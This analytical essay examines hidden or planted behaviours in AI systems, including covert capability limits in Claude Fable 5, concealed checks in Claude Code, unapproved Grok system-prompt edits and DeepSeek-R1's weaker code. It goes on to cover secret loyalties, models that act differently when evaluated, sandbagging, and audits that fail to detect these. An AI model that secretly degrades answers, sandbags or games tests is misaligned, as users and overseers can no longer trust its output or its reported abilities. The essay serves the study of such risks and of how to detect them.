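Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but comes with extra safeguards. Most of these are visible to users. For example, if a request touches on a restricted area of cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.

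Anthropic handled requests about building frontier models, such as questions about designing AI chips, differently. According to the original system card, Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the limits would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to about 30 per cent of it or more. The real share was probably lower, because AI companies probably use the model far more than average.

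The limits were clearly deliberate company policy. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes early prototypes that caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, and further checks before launch. The subject of a request triggered the limits. It is less clear whether they harmed anyone. A researcher might have relied on an answer without knowing that Anthropic had weakened it, but the critics quoted in the press objected to the policy itself and did not describe any actual loss.

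Anthropic gave safety reasons. It worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", although it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break this rule.

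Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that objections began within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

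Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, but asked why it had not done the same for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI".

Several critics suspected that Anthropic's motive was to protect its lead. The behaviour doesn't show whether they were right, because a limit on rivals' research protects that lead even if the safety concern is sincere.

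By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and announced that it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for gaps, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic now called its decision to use invisible limits "the wrong tradeoff".

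The explanation is plausible, but it resembles the reasoning behind Uber's Greyball, that people who don't notice a restriction won't try to get around it. The important difference is that Uber was evading law enforcement and told nobody, while Anthropic was enforcing its own rules and had published a description.

Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model instead get a refusal with a reason. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction too.

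### Was the limit in Fable 5 hidden?

Anthropic could fairly say that it had hidden nothing, since anyone could read the system card. Disclosure also worked well. Outsiders found the relevant paragraph in the 319-page document on the day of release, and the company changed course within about two days. By contrast, the product cases in the table of delays took a median of six years to become public.

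But the disclosure did not help users judge a particular answer, and outsiders could not check the figure of 0.03 per cent. Without the paragraph disclosing the limits, outsiders might not have noticed them, because mediocre answers to hard questions are common.

The limit was therefore hidden from users but disclosed to the public, much like the weakened keys in Lotus Notes. It belongs in the count of deliberate cases, with a note that it was disclosed.

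A published description can also change. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, and a later chapter still mentions that those safeguards modified the model's capabilities while it was running. But the original wording is gone, so readers have to rely on copies such as Willison's to see what Anthropic first told its customers.

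### Undisclosed checks in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on customers' computers and sends their requests to the model. In 2026 a Reddit user found that it covertly checked users for links to China. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the check applied to people who connected through an intermediary server. It tested whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the server's address pointed to China or a Chinese AI lab. Claude Code then reported the result to Anthropic through changes to the system prompt's text that were too small for a person to notice.

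The Reddit user dated the check to a version released on 2 April. The release notes didn't mention the check, and its code was disguised so that a simple text search would not find it. Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed that the team had launched it in March as an "experiment" against unauthorised resellers and *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. He said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the check for a while. On 1 July, Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported that Anthropic was removing it. Malwarebytes noted that the company had not published a detailed account of the feature.

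Anthropic had a recognisable reason for the check, since it does not sell Claude in China and says that Chinese labs get around this by buying access through resellers. Companies also rarely publish their fraud checks, because that would help people evade them. However, Claude Code can read files and run commands on a customer's computer, so its users have to trust that it isn't secretly reporting on them. The check also covered people who had nothing to do with a rival lab, such as individual Chinese developers who used Claude from abroad or through a foreign connection.

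This is a clearer case of concealment than Fable 5, because Anthropic explained the check only after an outsider exposed it. The harm seems to have been smaller, mainly a loss of privacy. Shihipar attributed the check to his team, and it is not public whether senior management approved it.

A leak revealed another concealed feature. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported on 31 March that Anthropic had published Claude Code's source code by mistake. In that code, alex000kim (2026) found a function that could add descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. These decoys would spoil the data of any competitor that recorded the traffic to train its own model. Anthropic clearly wrote the function on purpose, but it was behind a switch, and the source code doesn't show how many customers ever had it turned on.

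The leaked code also included an "undercover mode" for Anthropic's staff. When staff contribute to public software projects, the mode instructs the model not to mention internal code names or the name Claude Code. Trend Micro describes this as protection against accidental leaks, but alex000kim objects that other contributors would not learn that an AI had written the code. Anthropic removes the mode from the version it gives customers, so it doesn't count as hidden behaviour in a commercial product.

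### Three different episodes with Grok

Grok answers questions on the social network X, which Musk also controls, and in its own app. In 2025 it attracted attention three times for political answers that had some connection to Musk. The causes were different, so the episodes have to be judged separately. (A fourth controversy, in which an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler that July, was about offensive content and not about a concealed function. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI apologised for it.)

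In February, users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

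The instruction was plainly deliberate and had a narrow trigger. It was only partly hidden, since xAI let users read the system prompt, which Babuschkin cited as evidence that the system was working. But someone who asked Grok who spread misinformation, without reading the prompt, would not have known it was leaving out certain sources. By xAI's account, an insider wrote the instruction, though not one like Eddie Tipton, who rigged lotteries for his own gain. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this account, and the change favoured the company's owner.

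On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported xAI's explanation that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, but it did not name the person responsible. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that Musk often shares claims about violence against white South Africans, but this doesn't show that he ordered the change.

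Someone deliberately wrote this instruction too, but its effect was so obvious that it lasted only a few hours. A similar instruction limited to questions about South Africa might have survived much longer. In February one xAI employee could change what Grok told the public without anyone's approval, and three months later someone could still do so by bypassing the review.

In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it compared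 the arguments on both sides at length.

The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owns xAI, and so turned to Musk's opinions when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In most of the tests by the news agency AFP, published in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, Grok did not cite Musk.

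The explanation is credible, especially because a small change of wording made such a difference and because users could see the searches. Someone who wanted a secretly loyal model would have good reason to hide them. The system prompt contained no instruction to search this way, but someone could still have encouraged the habit during training. Outsiders would need xAI's training data and records to check that, so the case should count as unestablished.

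### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. In November, the American security firm CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

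CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each paired with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It sent each version five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Without any description, 19 per cent of the answers had security flaws. When the description mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent had severe ones.

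Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking results, because it gave the exact rate for only this scenario. Each description produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline if that also comes from 250 answers. Among 120 descriptions, chance alone would produce about two increases of this size, so the suspicion is reasonable.

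However, chance is unlikely to explain the whole finding, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Another weakness is that a language model judged the answers. It was 91 per cent accurate at identifying flawed code in a sample of 85, so its error rate was about as large as the effect. But these errors would distort the comparison only if the judge made different mistakes for different customers.

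CrowdStrike tested the published model directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the finding concerns the model's weights. The firm still thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. A model can then produce worse work when such a name appears, without anyone intending it. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training into unrelated behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

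The list of affected groups supports this explanation. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) summarises a news report that the model also wrote more flawed code for the Islamic State. Someone sabotaging Beijing's political opponents would have no obvious reason to include that group, but a model that had learned to associate condemned groups in general with bad results would probably treat them all alike.

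DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the answer. These refusals are more likely to result from deliberate training, but they were not hidden. Users could see them, whereas a customer who received insecure code had no such warning.

### Counting the AI cases

| Case | Deliberate | Public information beforehand | Location | Author |
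|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, February 2025 | yes | readable system prompt | system prompt | employee without approval, according to xAI |
| Grok's answers about South Africa, May 2025 | yes | none known | system prompt | unnamed person without approval, according to xAI |
| Grok 4 consulting Musk's views, July 2025 | not established | searches visible to users | probably weights | none known |
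| DeepSeek-R1's less secure code, 2025 | not established | none known | weights | none known |
| Decoys in Claude Code, found March 2026 | yes, but use unconfirmed | none known | software around the model | company |
| China check in Claude Code, 2026 | yes | none known | software around the model | company team |
| Limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | yes | system card | changes to the model while it ran | company policy |

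Four cases are known to have been both deliberate and in use: the two changes to Grok's system prompt, the China check and the limits in Fable 5. The first three involved only the model's instructions or the software around it. Fable 5 is harder to classify. Its original system card listed methods ranging from changing the instructions to making small adjustments to the model itself, but Fable 5 had the same underlying weights as Mythos 5.

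No developer in the table has been shown to have released a model after deliberately training a hidden behaviour into its weights, although researchers have built such models as experiments. This is only weakly reassuring, because the two cases that probably involve the weights are the ones in which intent is unknown.

The February 2025 instruction comes closest to a secret loyalty, because it protected the reputation of two particular people and was not disclosed to the user. It was very simple, with a narrow trigger and a fixed response, and anyone who read the system prompt could find it. Anthropic instead used the China check and the decoys to stop competitors from copying its models, and the limits in Fable 5 made it harder for competitors to build their own.

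The table leaves out ordinary updates made without telling users. Platformer mentions one that made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, and Goldman mentions developers' complaints that quiet changes to Claude Code made it worse. Such updates can harm users, but they don't necessarily involve a hidden function.

The four established cases are a minimum, because a fuller count would include two other practices. One is switching users to a different model without telling them. The other is entering a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking while selling a different version. This would resemble a defeat device, because the product on sale would not be the one that passed the test.

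These cases are also far too few to establish a base rate. If ten companies counted as frontier developers in 2025 and 2026, two of them, Anthropic and xAI, had an established case, a rate of 20 per cent. Even if the ten were a random sample of such companies, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. If there were only five frontier developers, the rate would be 40 per cent and the range 5 to 85 per cent.

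The rate depends just as much on how we define hidden behaviour. If we exclude Fable 5 because Anthropic disclosed it, and both Grok cases because xAI says it never approved them, only the China check remains, and the rate among ten developers falls to 10 per cent. Counting cases per year doesn't help much either, because Anthropic and xAI each had two of the four cases, and a second case at the same company is little evidence about other developers.

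The share of hidden behaviour that gets detected is also unknown, and it probably differs greatly between developers. Nearly every case in the table was discovered because the developer had let outsiders inspect something. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and Grok answers many questions in public. DeepSeek published its weights, Anthropic published a long system card, and Claude Code runs on customers' own computers. A developer that keeps its model and instructions on its own servers and publishes little about them gives outsiders far less to examine, so its absence from the table is little evidence that it has hidden nothing.

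## How far do the product cases carry over to AI models?

Because so few AI cases are on record, anyone judging the risk of planted behaviour has to draw on cases from older products. How relevant those cases are depends on who would plant the behaviour. They are informative about companies that want money and intelligence services that want information, but they include almost no evidence about company leaders who want power.

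### Who might plant a behaviour, and why?

A developer might make its model favour the developer's own products or those of a paying sponsor. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect this. Models are expensive to train and run, usage is growing faster than revenue, and paid placement could help close the gap.

Some researchers worry more about a model that is secretly loyal to its developer's own leader, because it could help him take power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did their work, a small group could seize power without them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) add in *AI Integrity* that senior executives can often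 override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless consider states the most likely to tamper with a model. States have the money, the skills and a history of sabotaging weapons programmes and industrial control systems. The main restraint is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if caught. Banerjee and Aarne consider employees with access a moderate threat. An insider might act out of ideology or a grievance, or for a foreign intelligence service, and would know where the company's monitoring has gaps.

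Outsiders without any access could publish harmful text and hope that a developer trains on it. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher weakened DeepSeek-R1's safeguards this way in 2025. But an outsider can't control whether the text gets past the developer's filters or has the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne think it's unclear whether this method could ever produce a sophisticated loyalty.

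They do not treat criminals who want money as leading suspects, because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. That reasoning doesn't apply to developers seeking commercial gain, which was the motive in most of the product cases.

### Which parts of the worry have precedents?

Companies do hide harmful functions when the gain is large enough, as at least a third of the makers of American diesel cars did. Airline booking systems are an especially close precedent for commercial favouritism in AI models. In the 1980s American Airlines ran Sabre, a computer system that travel agents used to sell many airlines' flights. Agents often sold from the first screen of results, so a high ranking was valuable.

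US regulators first imposed rules on airline reservation systems in November 1984 to remedy competition problems, according to the Department of Justice. Less than two years later, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Delta had accused its rival American Airlines of keeping two timetables for competitive routes. American allegedly gave the one that did not show its actual flight times to Sabre, which ranked shorter flights higher. This was only an allegation, but a competitor had the knowledge to spot such a trick and a reason to complain about it.

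Current US federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, allow a booking system to favour certain airlines if it displays a clear notice at the top of each page of results. Customers therefore see the notice while choosing a flight, whereas a disclosure in an AI developer's system card is not shown to people as they use the model.

Users probably would not notice a chatbot's bias unless told about it, and might not resist it even then. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4 per cent of readers picked one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2 per cent did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be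 due to chance.

When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but 40.7 per cent still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6 per cent reported any bias. Each reader made one choice in one session, so people might become more suspicious over months of use. But doctors saw Practice Fusion's alert for almost three years without exposing it. This kind of bias is much easier to find by comparing thousands of conversations than by taking part in a single conversation.

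The product cases also suggest that a group large enough to hide harmful behaviour can keep the secret. Dozens of people knew at Volkswagen and at Uber. If AI systems did some of the work, fewer people would need to know. By Grimes's formula, cutting the group from 40 people to four would lower the risk of a leak over nine years to roughly a tenth of what it was, or between 0.015 and 0.9 per cent. But outside researchers made most of the discoveries in the table of delays, and involving fewer people would not prevent discoveries of that kind.

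With fewer helpers, there are also fewer people who might refuse. This check was weak at Volkswagen, where engineers objected three times and managers overruled them each time. It may matter more in a coup, where the people asked to help would risk prison or their lives.

The product cases are poor precedents for a model loyal to a company leader. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, the blood-testing company Theranos and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. These cases show that managers can deceive outsiders for years, but in none of them did a leader make a product serve him personally against its users. Volkswagen's software helped the company sell cars, and Enron's fraud was in its accounts. The instruction in Grok's system prompt that protected Musk is a closer precedent, but xAI blamed it on an employee who had acted without approval.

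States have a much stronger record, although nearly all of it concerns encryption. Makers of cipher machines were unusually attractive targets because their customers were foreign governments with secrets. AI models are becoming more like cipher machines in this respect. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. A state that could influence the answers AI gives these employees would gain an advantage it could not get from a diesel engine or a coupon finder.

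### Reading code and reading weights

Nobody can read a model's weights like code, so comparing two releases doesn't show an investigator how the model's behaviour has changed. Investigators also can't search the weights for a known defeat device, as Contag and colleagues did with engine software. Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag altered code, but a behaviour learned from tampered data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

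Cruder tampering, such as replacing a developer's finished weights with a different set, is easier to catch because a *checksum* would reveal it. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. A matching checksum shows that nobody has altered the weights since the developer recorded it, but it can't show that nobody planted harmful behaviour during training. Volkswagen's cars would have passed such a check, because they contained the software Volkswagen meant to install.

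Models are easier to test repeatedly than most physical products, because anyone with access can put the same question to a model thousands of times and change a single word. The researchers who exposed Volkswagen tested three cars, while CrowdStrike sent DeepSeek-R1 more than 30,000 requests. More requests help only if the testers think of the right question, which is unlikely when the trigger is narrow.

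### Accidental favouritism as cover

Models already favour certain companies and people, though as far as anyone knows, nobody planted these preferences. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that needed an outside service, such as file storage or translation. Ten of the models came from companies that sell such services or have close ties to one that does. Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than three independent models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects by themselves, the gap reached 39.2 points.

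Catal and colleagues warn that these results are not evidence of intent, and a difference between two Google models supports this. On the simpler tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest preference for its own company's services, but the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro chose them less often than the independent models did. A deliberate company policy would probably have pushed both models in the same direction.

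A planted preference is much harder to prove if similar preferences often arise by accident. Suppose that one developer in ten had planted a preference for its own services, that a planted preference always showed up in tests, and that 60 per cent of the other developers' models showed one by accident. A model that showed the preference would then have only a 16 per cent chance of being a planted case (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6)). If only 5 per cent of the other developers' models showed one by accident, the chance would be 69 per cent. These inputs are invented, apart from the 60 per cent, which assumes that all six preferences in the study were accidental.

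Something like loyalty to a leader can also arise in AI models by accident. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company in 5,757 trials. Their advice leaned towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to favour him.

Such favouritism often follows the role a model currently has. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company went with the identity the researchers had just assigned them. Investigators can use this to tell some cases apart. If a model stops favouring an executive when someone else becomes its supervisor, the role probably explains the behaviour. It would be far more suspicious if the model kept favouring the same person whoever was in charge.

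### What makes planting harder

Training is imprecise, which is a problem for insiders as well as outsiders. A programmer who writes a fixed password into a router knows exactly what it will do. Someone who trains a preference into a model can't be sure that it will appear in the intended conversations and no others. Grok's comments about South Africa came from a written instruction, which is easier to control than training, and they still appeared in answers about baseball. But an insider can test the result and try again, which an outsider who publishes text and waits cannot do.

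Developers also replace their models far more often than carmakers replace engines, and a planted behaviour has to survive each replacement. Companies have kept a hidden behaviour going through changes to a product when they wanted to. Volkswagen refined its software after the first version had apparently damaged parts, and Honey's thresholds changed over several years. This is harder for a lone insider. Eddie Tipton's code lasted because the lotteries kept using his program, and he might have lost his advantage if they had commissioned a new one every few months.

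This protection could weaken as models help to build their successors. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model with hidden goals might tamper with the training of the next one. The product cases don't help us assess this risk, because products such as engine controllers don't help design their replacements.

When companies compete, outsiders can compare a suspicious model with its rivals. The BMW in the West Virginia tests made it harder to blame the route for the Volkswagens' emissions, and independent models gave Catal and colleagues a similar comparison. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and changed the company name attached to the post they were judging. Some of Anthropic's Claude models gave higher estimates when the name was Anthropic. Two GPT models did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a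 slightly lower estimate for Google.

A comparison like this can identify an unusual model, but it can't reveal a bias that all the models share or establish why a model differs. Millions of users may stumble on odd behaviour, as they did with Grok, but the Salvi experiment suggests that they are poor at noticing a mild bias in advice that seems reasonable.

### Is a model that behaves better in tests a defeat device?

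The obvious counterpart to Volkswagen's software is a model that recognises when someone is evaluating it. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), Ferrara proposes using the legal term "defeat device" for such models. His test requires that the model detect an evaluation, that its behaviour change as a result without any open acknowledgement, and that the change produce a more favourable result than ordinary use would. This excludes safety filters that openly refuse requests and models that simply do worse on unfamiliar questions.

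Ferrara leaves intent out of the definition because he thinks this behaviour can arise from training alone. Models learn from a great deal of text about tests and monitoring, and developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like. A model can therefore learn to give such answers mainly when a situation resembles a test. Ferrara classes 19 of his 30 cases as having emerged in this way and 11 as engineered. He chose the cases to illustrate different types, with no more than two of each, so these numbers don't show how common either origin is.

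The definition puts deliberate fraud and unintended side effects in the same category. Of the 11 engineered cases on the list, three are experiments in which researchers built the behaviour themselves, and two involve test questions that ended up in training data, which Ferrara calls incidental. Four more involve models that suppress political content depending on the subject or language of a question. This suppression need not involve an evaluation.

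Only one of the 11 closely resembles a manufacturer presenting a special product to the inspector. In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" in the public ranking LMArena, where it briefly came second, but released a different version to the public. Even this case is milder than Volkswagen's, because the word "Experimental" was a hint that the versions differed, and LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its rules the way LMArena expected.

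Ferrara's definition is closer to the EU's rule for diesel engines, which doesn't require intent, than to the English High Court's narrower one. The broader approach protects users better, because when a product behaves differently in tests than in use, the test results mislead the people who rely on them whether or not anyone planned the difference. But his definition is a poor basis for estimating how often developers deceive, since Ferrara classifies most of his cases as having no deceiver.

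He would also borrow the principle from emissions law that a maker is liable for an engineered device without proof of fault. He leaves open who should be liable for a device that nobody engineered. The answer affects incentives, because a developer liable only for deliberate behaviour benefits from keeping few records of what it intended.

### Are planted loyalties easier to defend against than accidents?

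Banerjee compares planted loyalties with *misalignment*, meaning goals that a model picks up in training without anyone intending it. He argues that a planted loyalty has a human culprit, whom the authorities can deter, catch and exclude. It also has a principal, the person or organisation the model is loyal to, whose name testers can look for. Kwon and colleagues likewise call the specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold".

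He estimates that about 25 principals deserve high priority, mainly senior officials of hostile states, officials of the United States and its allies, and the heads of AI companies. Including every technical insider at the leading developers would add 500 to 2,000 people. Unintended goals, by contrast, could be almost anything, so nobody can list them all.

Past cases can be used to test the list of principals. It would have included Musk, as well as the CIA and the BND, the principals behind Crypto AG. Tipton would have been on the longer list of insiders. The list of principals would have left out Purdue, which was only a customer of Practice Fusion. Any company that buys or sells advertising could be a principal of that kind, so the claim that there are few principals is reasonable for plots to gain political power but wrong for commercial favouritism.

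Testing even a short list of 25 names in 100 situations, with 50 repetitions each, takes 125,000 requests, about four times as many as CrowdStrike sent. Testing 2,000 names takes ten million. If the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of names the model doesn't favour, it would also produce about 100 false alarms among the 2,000, not counting any names the model really does favour by accident. Testers can demand stronger evidence, but then they will miss weaker loyalties.

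Knowing whom a model is secretly loyal to doesn't reveal when it will act on that loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors did better once they knew whom the model was loyal to, but their success rate remained low.

Banerjee also expects secret loyalties to be independent across developers, because one attacker is unlikely to get into all of them. Rival models could then check each other's work. The product cases give less reason to expect independence. Bosch supplied engine controllers to both Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler, intelligence services controlled most of the known makers of cipher machines, and Dual_EC reached many companies through a single standard. AI developers that train on the same public text, or on answers from each other's models, could also share a problem. Banerjee accepts that the check fails if one developer pulls far ahead of the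 rest.

He thinks an attacker would probably have an AI system do the technical work, so the instructions would appear in the company's chat logs. Written records provided much of the proof against Volkswagen and Practice Fusion. But in both cases investigators obtained them only after something else had raised suspicion, and employees had deleted files. A chief executive might also be able to control the logs.

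The idea that defenders need to catch each culprit only once holds in some cases but not others. It fits someone like Tipton, who went to prison, but Volkswagen settled a defeat-device case in 1974 and began another deception about three decades later. Culprits who work for a foreign state are also hard to punish or exclude, and the China-linked hackers whom Bloomberg blamed for altering Juniper's firewalls may be an example.

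The largest weakness in the argument is that a culprit can study the defence. Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test and added a steering-wheel check to recognise it more reliably. When a goal arises by accident, nobody outside the model improves it each time the auditors change their methods. Banerjee is probably right that planted loyalties are easier to deter and, for political plots, easier to search for, but he goes too far in calling them strictly easier to defend against.

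### A reference class for each threat

No single base rate fits all these threats. For each threat, the table below gives the closest group of past cases and whether the differences between products and AI models should raise or lower the estimate. These adjustments are judgements, and none is precise enough to express as a percentage.

| Threat | Nearest reference class | Direction of adjustment | Confidence |
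|---|---|---|---|
| Developer favours its own products or a sponsor's | companies that profited from steering users, such as Practice Fusion and Honey | up, because users rarely notice and accidental favouritism provides cover | moderate that it will happen somewhere, low for any rate |
| Loyalty to a company leader | managers who hid a function for years, as at Volkswagen | down, because the motive has no clear precedent; up if AI replaces human helpers | very low |
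| Planting by or for a state | makers of cipher equipment | well down for a typical developer; up as governments come to rely on its models | moderate that states will try, low that they will succeed |
| Lone insider | Tipton's lottery software and the unapproved changes to Grok | down for a lasting change to the weights; little change for a system prompt | low, because nobody knows how many insiders had the opportunity |
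| Poisoned data from outside | tampering by outsiders, as at Juniper | down for a precise loyalty; up for crude damage, which requires no break-in | low |

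## Can an audit find behaviour planted in a model?

Researchers have studied this question by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. Some auditors could run only a *black-box audit*, which, like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, examines only inputs and outputs. Others could run a *white-box audit*, which also examines the model's weights, source code or training data.

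Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared audits with and without access to a model's weights and training data in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the automatic scoring system used in training would reward, even if users would not want it. Four teams had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing the objective. Three teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

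The winning teams found their main evidence in the training data, in some cases with tools that read the model's internal state and led them to the right documents. The only team without the data failed, but that may reflect the team as well as its access. Real training data may also be less revealing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the data behind a harmful behaviour might be extremely rare, or that no specific data might be responsible.

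### Fifty-six test models

Testing auditing tools on one model can't show which of them work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 56 test models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admitted to. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent did the auditing, so the researchers could repeat each audit 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent ended every audit with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a second AI model judged whether any was right.

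| Tools and models | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone, all 56 models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all 56 models | 58.0% |
| Average of all tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| Average of all tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained the models, and this mattered about as much as the choice of tool. The best tool was a black-box one that used a helper model to write many different texts for the test model to continue. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on half of the 56 models.

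Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it. One test model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The agent received summaries that described this directly, but mistook the behaviour for flattery.

The behaviours the agent found also depended on its method. With summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations, it discovered in 41 of 64 audits that a model gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But with Petri it discovered in only 37 audits that a model withheld information from users who might harm animals, compared with 60 when it had only chat. An auditor therefore probably gains more from adding a second method than from repeating the first.

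### The problem of false alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the test can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include such models. It studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a second team had to say which.

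After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right. They had done better in a practice round, when the other team made little effort to fool them. Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to establish a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the result shows that competent people with inside access can do worse than chance.

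More encouragingly, the researchers also restored each sandbagging model's full ability by training it on a single correct answer from the test. Some models that were not sandbagging improved too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to remove sandbagging without learning whether it was there.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A narrower search can be much more reliable. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed to find backdoors in models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and collects phrases that recur. It then ranks the phrases by how strongly they disturb the model's internal processing, and checks whether adding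 one to an ordinary question changes the answer.

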